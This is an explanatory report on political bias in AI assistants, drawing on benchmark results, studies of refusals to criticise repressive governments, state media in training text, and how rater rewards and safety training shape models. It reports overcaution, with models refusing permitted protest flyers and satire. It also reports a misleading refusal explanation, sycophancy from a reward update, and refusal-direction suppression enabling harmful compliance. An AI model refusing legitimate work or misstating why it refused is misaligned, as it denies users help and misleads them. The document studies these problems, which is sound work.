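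| Developer | Score, November 2025 | Score, May 2026 | Refusals, May 2026 | Volunteered counterarguments, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% | 8% | 37% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% | 3% | 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% | 1% | 37% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% | 10% | 30% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
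| DeepSeek | not reported | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% | 7% | 27% |

Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored about 90% in 2026, and differences of a point or two between them mean little. GPT-5.5 graded the 2026 answers, including its own, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded Claude's in 2025.

### Why did Grok score 96% and then 53%?

Phan and colleagues' results on their own set of paired subjects make it doubtful that xAI's changes to the model between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 explain the 43-point gap on another test of political fairness. Grok 4 scored 26.8% for symmetry and 74.2% for helpfulness on the paired subjects, and Grok 4.3 scored about the same, at 25.2% and 71.5%. Some versions in between did differ. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of any unmodified model in the main comparison, at 47.4% and 87.6%.

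A stricter grader doesn't explain the drop either. GPT-5.5 scored three other companies' models at about 90% on the same prompts, and earlier OpenAI graders have tended to be more lenient than those from other companies.

The models also ran under different settings. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with xAI's published system prompt and with extended reasoning on. Phan and colleagues ran their main test of Claude without Anthropic's system prompt, and probably tested Grok without xAI's. When they added Anthropic's prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, its scores for symmetry and helpfulness each changed by about 12 points. If xAI's prompt affects Grok by a similar amount, it might explain part of the gap but not most of it.

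Refusals can't account for all of the unevenness. Grok 4.3 refused 10% of requests, so even if each refusal fell in a different pair, refusals would make only 20% of pairs uneven. The grader found 47% uneven, so in at least 27% of pairs Grok must have answered both requests but helped one side noticeably more. The two scores don't establish that Grok became much less fair in six months, and the test that produced the 53% score should be repeated with the settings held constant.

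### Praise and criticism of paired subjects

The models did much worse on Phan and colleagues' own test. The researchers took 50 pairs of subjects, such as Islam and Christianity, and asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. They used five wordings, which made 1,000 pairs of requests per model. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for symmetry, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%.

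In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and instead offered a short critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations. When asked the same about Christianity, it wrote a ten-point indictment, ranging from sexual abuse to authoritarianism, with a brief defense at the end.

A symmetry score of 38% is an average of ratings on a three-step scale, so it does not mean that 62% of the pairs were biased. Some of the pairs also shouldn't get equal treatment. One matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the prompts include a request to argue that each is good. A model that argues less strongly for racism is not being unfair to the left, although "systemic racism" is the pair's left-coded subject. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any of them is.

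### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to fix the problem, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 that divide left from right in Western politics. From these they made 500 prompts asking the model how good or bad a position is and 500 asking it to describe a topic.

For the first kind of prompt, the training rewarded direct, substantive answers. For the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing answer on each topic. A grader then placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between them, with 3 as the balanced midpoint. The reward for an answer was its balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score. A balanced and fully helpful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but noncommittal answer earned 4, a helpful answer with a strong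 slant earned 3, and a useless answer earned 0.

The multiplication is meant to stop the model from becoming balanced by giving bland answers, and it seems to have worked. Qwen's even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts rose from 82% to 98%, the highest score in the comparison, while its refusals fell from 4% to zero. It included unprompted counterarguments in 43% of answers, up from 39%, so it did not become fairer by dropping them. On the paired subjects, its symmetry rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Graders from three other companies sometimes gave lower figures than GPT-5.5, but all ranked the trained model first overall.

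This is good evidence that uneven treatment is avoidable in language models, since training on about 1,000 prompts removed much of it. It is weaker evidence that the resulting behavior is desirable. The reward defines balance as the midpoint between two slanted answers from Gemini, which could be false balance where the evidence favors one side.

While choosing a model to write the slanted answers, the researchers found another small asymmetry. When asked for a subtly right-wing answer, GPT-5.5 refused or slanted the answer leftward 1.9% of the time, mostly on topics involving race and identity. It never refused or slanted rightward when asked for a subtly left-wing one. Refusing to write disguised propaganda is defensible, but the case for refusing applies equally to both sides.

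### What "con" means in the multilingual study

The multilingual study by Amayuelas and colleagues is much larger, with about 74,000 passages by 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages. It rated 85.5% of the pairs as even-handed, 13.4% as more helpful to the supporting side, and 1.2% as more helpful to the opposing side.

The models also hedged more on the con side, by an average of 0.43 points on the five-point scale. Every model showed this gap, and so did every language when averaged across models. The gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points across languages and was near the top of that range in English and German.

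"Con" here means opposed to the phrase the researchers attached to each topic, not "conservative". Opposing "environmental policies", "gender policies" or "migration flows" is mostly a right-wing position in the United States, but critics of "national identity" or "defense operations" are more likely to be on the left. The average of 0.43 combines both kinds of topic, so it doesn't measure how much more the models hedge right-wing views.

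The even-handedness results by topic look more like a political pattern. Gender, immigration and climate change were the three worst topics, with 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, while the other eleven were all above 82%. Every model did worse on those three. If models merely tended to avoid arguing against things, the problem should have been spread more evenly across topics.

Some of the hedging may still come from how the requests were worded. Two of the five con phrasings asked for text "questioning" or "challenging" a position, which is milder than opposing it outright, whereas the pro phrasings included "advocating for" and "defending". Researchers could test this by asking for an argument in favor of lower immigration instead of one against migration flows. If the extra caveats disappeared, the negative wording would be the cause.

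The average gap is also modest. On the grading scale, 1 means no hedging and 2 means one minor caveat. If the whole gap came from scores of 2 instead of 1, it would amount to one extra minor caveat in 43% of con passages. But the same average could also include a few topics on which the models hedge so heavily that they obscure the argument.

The gap ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4 Fast had similar gaps, from 0.36 to 0.38. Several of the 11 models are their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and the flagship versions might hedge differently.

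### The Washington Post's test

All these tests involve asking a model to take a side. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) instead looked at which arguments models make when they aren't asked for one side. The newspaper adapted more than two dozen questions from the researchers who had earlier asked Democrats and Republicans to rate models' answers. It then recorded whether each answer to its questions contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

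According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57%. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

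*Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026), a Fox News article, included a summary stating that ChatGPT "showed left-leaning bias 80% of the time" without describing the test conditions. The Post had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves room for perhaps two arguments. It also used the developers' interface with no personalization, as AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes, so users of the ordinary app may see different results. The replication on LessWrong, which removed the word limit and made other changes, found far fewer one-sided answers.

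The word limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini had the same limit and nearly always included an argument from each side. A tight limit forces a model to prioritize some arguments over others, and GPT-5.5 usually prioritized the left's. This difference matters to users who ask for short answers or read only the first few lines of long ones.

### Left-leaning and near the middle

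Other methods place some of the same models close to the political center. Phan and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs from a list of 136 American policy proposals, then used the choices to place each model on a scale with 38 politicians and party platforms. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, close to Biden, and Claude Opus 4.7 was at −5.0. Grok 4.3 was at +3.0, slightly right of center.

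Grok 4.3 was slightly right of center on this scale, yet it gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in the Post's test. These findings are compatible because the scale records which policy a model picks when it has to choose, while the Post's test records which arguments it brings up. A model could choose lower taxes and still explain the tax debate mostly through the arguments that appear most often in its training text.

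Researchers can also accurately describe the same answers as "leaning left" or "mostly balanced", depending on how they summarize them. Suppose a model answers 30 questions, giving both sides in 20, only the left's arguments in 7 and only the right's in 3. Its one-sided answers favor the left more than twice as often as the right. But if each left-only answer counts as −1, each right-only answer as +1 and the rest as 0, the average is −0.13, which is very near the middle.

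Whether an assistant counts as centrist also depends on whom the researchers compare it with. Phan and colleagues used politicians, whose positions another language model had estimated. Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison showed that the midpoint between politicians can differ from where voters are.

### Refusal, hedging and selection

Outright refusals are now rare, but models still refuse con requests more often than pro requests. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 790 refusals by hand, about 1% of all passages. The models declined 554 con requests and 194 pro requests, or roughly 2.2% and 0.8% of the requests on each side, so a request for the case against something was almost three times as likely to be refused. GPT-5.4-mini, Upstage's Solar Pro 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus produced 84% of the refusals, so most users of most models would never encounter one on topics like these.

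Hedging isn't closely related to refusal. Mistral Large refused no requests but still hedged more on the con side, by 0.29 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 declined 33 con requests and only one pro request, but its hedging gap was just 0.16 points. A company that monitored only refusals would see a serious problem in Kimi K2 and none in Mistral Large.

A company can also reduce unequal treatment by making every answer more cautious. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its symmetry score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful, and users on both political sides got worse essays.

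How much Claude helped depended even more on the wording of the request. It scored 89.6% for helpfulness when told to argue that something was good or bad, and 38.9% when told to say how good or bad it was. The second wording asks Claude to endorse the judgment in its own voice, and Claude has a reasonable case for holding back. The low score is less worrying than it looks because users can usually get the argument by asking for one, although few will know that the phrasing matters so much.

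The leading models now differ most in their selection of arguments. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% on Anthropic's paired prompts, so each gave similar help to people who asked for opposite things. In the Post's test of open questions, GPT-5.5 gave only one side's arguments in at least four out of five answers, while Gemini did so in fewer than one in ten. Users can ask either model to write out the conservative case on an issue, but those who don't already know that case are much more likely to come across it in a short answer from Gemini.

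## Do assistants refuse criticism of governments that punish it?

Many assistants sometimes refuse to write criticism of governments that punish it. In March 2026, researchers asked ten widely used models for protest flyers and satirical verse about governments around the world. On average, the models refused more than twice as often when the target was in a country that punishes its critics. The requests came from Australia, where such material is legal. The reason for the refusals is harder to establish, but it determines whether a foreign government has, in effect, a heckler's veto over people it cannot arrest.

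### The Oversight Board's test

The test was run by the Oversight Board, a group of 20 experts that rules on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, and one of Meta's models was among the ten tested. The board says Meta had no role in the research, and Meta's model did not do especially well. The board may also want work in this field. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the board has suggested AI companies could benefit from its expertise, though none has publicly shown interest.

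The board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution, and the government as a whole. It sent each model seven requests about every target, five times each and always in English:

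- a flyer criticizing the target, for a protest in that country
- a limerick satirizing the target
- three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or had given people good reasons to protest
- an argument that violence against the target is justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The models gave 13,524 usable responses. They refused 14% of the requests for flyers and nonviolent limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones.

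After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the board estimated an odds ratio of 8.63, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so this does not mean the models were 8.63 times as likely to refuse. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.2. The adjusted figure is higher partly because it compares requests to the same model, whereas the raw averages mix models that refuse often with models that never refuse. The interval is wide because ten places are a small sample, however many responses the board collected from each model.

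### Which models refused, and for whom

The averages conceal large differences among models, as these results for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
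| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. A policy that Google applied to all its models could not explain this difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king. Five attempts per leader is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent split. When Claude refused to criticize Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote the flyers against Trump. The board warns that a model's explanation for refusing is unreliable evidence of why it refused. This explanation could also lead a user to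 believe that Claude was applying a rule evenly.

According to CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes*, models most often refused requests to criticize China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia. Taiwan came fifth, above Turkey, although Taiwan has strong protections for speech and Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested about Erdoğan. Laws against criticism are therefore an imperfect guide to what a model will refuse. Deference to Beijing doesn't obviously explain the Taiwan result, because the requests asked for criticism of Taiwan's own leaders and institutions, which Beijing has little reason to oppose.

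Models that gave opinions were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of these 232 "no" answers (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments. Danger is a reason to stay away from a protest, but it doesn't affect whether the protesters have a good cause. Answering "no" because protesters might be arrested therefore counts the government's threat in the government's favor.

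### Where was the protest?

The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model asked for a flyer about Thailand's king had reason to think that someone would hand it out in Thailand. A single insult to the king there can bring up to 15 years in prison. Only the user's internet address was Australian. The prompts did not mention Australia, and a model reached through a developer's interface usually has no access to the user's location.

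The board's example of the harm is a group in Brisbane that wants to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia. But the board did not ask any model to help with a protest in Brisbane, so its results do not show how models would treat that group. The limerick requests are better evidence of an effect on people abroad because they did not mention a protest. Models generally refused limericks less often than flyers. Either protecting the user or avoiding anything that might lead to political action could explain this difference.

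The board acknowledges that it used few prompts and did not test other languages, other user locations or the ordinary chat apps. It also says it cannot determine the cause of the gap. It counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals, so its refusal rates include some answers that look like compliance. Companies have since released newer models.

### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 policy topics, such as pensions and voter identification. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Half asked for help organizing other people, such as in a petition or boycott, and half asked for help with research or writing that one person could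 do alone. Within each half, some requests supported the government's policy and some opposed it. All the activities were peaceful and, according to the requests, lawful.

Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi supplied a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it directed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain why the same model would treat two otherwise identical requests differently. A broader comparison of Chinese and American models suggested that the Chinese models were especially prone to refuse political requests, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers dropped two of the American models.

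The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organize people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion or do research alone. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar distinction in a 2013 study of Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organize in support of government policy. Organizing raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for opposing the government. For nonpolitical events, such as a charity book drive, organizing raised it by only 8 points.

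The models did not copy the censors' distinction exactly, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticized a policy without organizing anyone. They do not seem to have mistaken this criticism for organizing. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labeled such criticism as not mobilizing 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organizing in China.

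The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set in a democracy was 62 points in English but 18 in Chinese. However, more than a fifth of the political answers in Chinese gave only partial or heavily qualified help, compared with about 2% in English. If those answers count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese is 32 points. Counting only outright refusals would therefore make the Chinese-language service look much more open than it is.

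### The American models' refusals

Four American models in the same experiment (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a democracy. The published totals imply that almost all of the refused requests were to organize people. The models refused about 44% of such requests set in China but only about 1% of requests to write or research something there alone. They refused roughly two-thirds of the requests to organize against a Chinese government policy and just under a quarter of those to organize in support of one.

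A concern for users' safety would produce roughly this pattern, because organizing opposition is the most dangerous of these activities in China. But a model that has only learned to associate protest in China with trouble could behave similarly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all the real comparison countries were democracies. Versions set in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam would show whether the models were reacting to China in particular or to any country that jails organizers.

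In the Oversight Board's results, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave favorable answers to 84% of the opinion questions it answered about China, 67% of those about Cambodia and 2% of those about Turkey. The low figure for Turkey suggests that the model does not generally defer to governments that punish critics.

### Chinese law

China gives its AI companies a reason to avoid some subjects. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or damages the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public, and regulators have audited how models answer politically sensitive questions.

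Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, and none of the other five refused more than 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or general caution probably doesn't explain it. Chinese-language training text doesn't fully explain it either, because switching the questions to English changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models.

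ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved causation. They also found false answers, which a count of refusals would miss. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

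### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company, because models learn from text that the government has controlled. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These were 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall, but 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

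To test whether such text matters, the researchers trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, further on it. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that after 64,000 documents the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

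The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Human raters who did not know which model or setting produced each answer judged the Chinese one more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favorably in its country's main language if the press there was less free. This correlation may have other causes, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

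Waight and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, but they measured how favorable answers were, not whether models refused. The Oversight Board's prompts were in English, and Chinese state media make up a much smaller share of English text than of Chinese text. A model trained on text that praises Xi would also be more likely to learn to write a flattering flyer than to cite laws against insulting a monarch, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. A model could have learned about those laws from independent news reports of people imprisoned under them. If so, accurate reporting on repression may have contributed to the refusals, though nobody has tested this.

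There is no sign that Beijing arranged any of this. In their commentary *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that governments may shape training text without meaning to when they control the press at home. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the researchers still expect governments to try it deliberately.

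### Conflicts with the countries swapped

Models might treat some countries differently because those countries are controversial, whether or not they punish critics. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law, such as war crimes. The second prompt in each pair swapped the attacker and the victim. Seven models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one side. Another model then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries.

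All seven models were less even-handed about countries in a real conflict or dispute than about invented or uncontested ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. These controls matter because the models were somewhat inconsistent even about invented countries. The models were least even-handed about China and Taiwan (an average score of 5.33) and Russia and Ukraine (5.24). Abboud and colleagues suggest that these conflicts may be more prominent in training text or may trigger developers' safeguards.

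Some of the unevenness came from models that rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. One of Alibaba's Qwen models did this in 22.3% of the contested pairs, and a larger Qwen model did so in 14.2%. Both were much less even-handed in disputes involving China than in others. MiniMax's model, which is also Chinese, showed no comparable increase in unevenness, so a developer's nationality does not determine how its model behaves. All seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a user abroad can encounter such a restriction without using the developer's own service.

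### Is this a heckler's veto by a state?

Here the hostile audience would be a foreign government. It could cause refusals without contacting the company or the user, by punishing critics at home so reliably that the company, or the model it trains, treats criticism of that government as dangerous. A refusal counts as a heckler's veto only if the government's hostility is the reason for it.

Chinese models plausibly refuse to criticize the Chinese government because it punishes criticism, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. They refuse requests about China that they fulfill for other places, they are especially reluctant to help people organize, and their makers answer to a regulator that demands restrictions. Within China, this is ordinary state censorship carried out by companies. It resembles a heckler's veto more closely when it affects a user in Canada, because China's rules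 cover services offered to the public inside China. A company that applies the same restrictions elsewhere may be trying to avoid displeasing the regulator, or may not want to train a second model.

The case is weaker for American models because several explanations remain possible. One is legal caution, since a company with staff or customers in Thailand might worry about Thai courts. The Oversight Board notes that many developers tell users to obey local laws. Refusing criticism for that reason would be close to a full heckler's veto. But the contrast between Google's two models counts against a uniform company policy, and the companies have offered little explanation. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

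Refusing out of concern for the user's safety is kinder, but the government's threat still determines what the user can get. American courts expect the police to protect a threatened speaker before silencing them. An assistant can't protect anyone in Bangkok, but it can explain the risk and then write the flyer. A Thai dissident probably understands the danger better than the assistant, while a tourist might not.

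If a model refuses because of associations in its training text, nobody has predicted how a government would react. The government's power still affects what people abroad can obtain, but the company has overlooked a problem rather than given in to a threat. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board who worked on its study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects. A general tendency to avoid sensitive subjects would have even less to do with foreign governments, and it would help explain why models refused so many requests about Taiwan.

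Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the board's finding a "real problem" of censorship and contrasts it with the Federal Trade Commission's more speculative worry about hidden ideological slant. "Censorship" may fairly describe what the user experiences, but the word implies that someone is censoring, and nobody has identified a censor for the American models.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

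Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of a request. The predictions below are approximate, and more than one cause may affect the same model.

| Change to the request | User's safety | Company's legal caution | State-controlled training text | General sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a protest against Thailand's king from Bangkok to Canberra | Far fewer refusals | Somewhat fewer | Little change | Little change |
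| Ask for a rally that supports the government | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Little change |
| Write the request in the country's main language | Possibly more refusals | Possibly more refusals | Answers favor the government more | Little change |
| Replace a free but disputed place with an obscure dictatorship | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals | Fewer refusals |

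Liu and colleagues compared requests to organize in support of Chinese policy with requests to organize against it. The American models refused far fewer of the supportive requests, which suggests that the topic's general sensitivity doesn't fully explain their refusals. The Chinese models' reluctance to help organize even supportive rallies suggests that their refusals were partly a response to organizing itself. In the Oversight Board's study, the high refusal rate for requests about Taiwan suggests that general sensitivity played a role, at least for the two Claude models that refused most often.

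The most informative change would be to move the protest to Canberra, which none of these studies tried. This would remove most of the danger to the person handing out the flyer while keeping the king, the criticism and the flyer the same. It would also directly test the board's claim about people in Brisbane. If refusals continued, researchers could retrain an open-weight model with and without state media, as Waight and colleagues did, but count refusals instead of favorable answers. Legal caution would be hard to confirm as a cause without a company's internal records.

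The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights law. It also asks them to check for restrictions that their models learned unintentionally and to pass on what they know to businesses that build on those models. When a law or government pressure has influenced a refusal, the Board wants companies to tell users and name the country and the restriction. Social media companies already do some of this when they remove posts.

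A company can notify users when it has deliberately blocked something. If a model picked up the restriction from its training, however, the company may not know about it, and the model's own explanation may be as false as Claude's rule about political figures. Companies could still find such restrictions, without first knowing the cause, by regularly sending their models the same request with different countries' names in it.

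## Why do assistants avoid or soften some views?

An assistant may handle an opinion badly because its training text rarely states that opinion well, because the people who scored its answers disliked the opinion, or because training against harmful requests led it to avoid merely controversial ones too. The company that makes the assistant may also have chosen to have it avoid or soften the opinion, which would be a heckler's veto if the company did so to avoid complaints. Experiments have shown how training can change which views a model favors or how readily it refuses. The evidence about company decisions comes mostly from what companies have written, often just after an embarrassment.

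### The balance of opinion in training text

In a 2023 experiment, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles and Reddit posts from the American left, right and center. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally moved slightly toward the politics of the new text. Models trained on left-wing text were also better at spotting hate speech against minorities, and those trained on right-wing text were better at spotting it against groups such as white people and Christians. A filter built on such a model could therefore be stricter with one side without anyone intending it.

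Experiments with Chinese state media, described above, found a similar effect in a more recent model. Company policy probably isn't the whole explanation, since even Gab's openly conservative chatbot leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

It is harder to tell how much of the political lean in commercial assistants comes from pretraining. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 24 chat models eleven political questionnaires, and most came out left of center. Five models that had only been through pretraining scored close to the center, which might mean the lean comes from later training. But those five often failed to give coherent answers, and Rozado considered their results inconclusive.

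### What raters reward

Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a *reward model*, a system that predicts which answer people would prefer and scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. In the usual method, the scores r of answers A and B are related to people's choices by

Probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training on human ratings can turn a modest preference for caveats into a near-constant habit. Suppose raters compare a direct essay arguing for lower immigration with one full of caveats, and 60% prefer the one with caveats. The reward model learns to score that essay higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behavior, weighted by a number called β. The best balance multiplies the odds of writing the version with caveats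 by e^(0.41 ÷ β). If the assistant originally wrote each version half the time, it would write the one with caveats 60% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time.

Real training usually stops short of this optimum and combines many goals. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant, even though two in five raters preferred the direct essay.

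Raters are also a small and unusual group. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In their 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that these raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and warned that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues looked for the political effect of training with human feedback in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Models trained without human feedback came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with it came closer to the views of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One of them expressed approval of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability, although the public was divided. The models differed in other ways too,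 so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' influence.

For their 2024 paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT had GPT-3.5 write more than 13,000 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Several publicly available reward models tended to score the left-wing statements higher. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as scientific facts. These models also favored the left-wing statements, especially on climate, energy and labor unions, but the preference was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

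The result makes it harder to blame raters alone, because the left-wing lean appeared even when nobody had rated political opinions. The lean may have come from the pretrained models. Some left-wing statements on climate may also have been more accurate than the right-wing statements they were paired with. GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair, and it may have made the left-wing ones more persuasive.

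Ratings can also push an assistant away from its maker's policy. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user found an answer false, badly written or just unwelcome. If enough people give a thumbs-down to an opinion because they dislike it, an assistant trained on those ratings could learn to avoid it. This would be close to a heckler's veto, although nobody at the company would have decided to give in to the objections.

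### Safety training that spreads too far

Developers train assistants to refuse help with things like bomb-making and harassment. The assistant learns the boundary from examples, and it may rely on a superficial feature such as an alarming word. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of them. Without that prompt it fully refused 14%, so both its instructions and its training contributed.

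Federico Bianchi and colleagues showed in another 2023 experiment that safety examples can cause this behavior. Adding a few hundred to a Llama model's training data made the model much safer, but adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues suggested a mechanism in 2024, when they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models. Suppressing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If different kinds of request trigger the same pattern, training a model to refuse one kind could easily affect how it responds to another.

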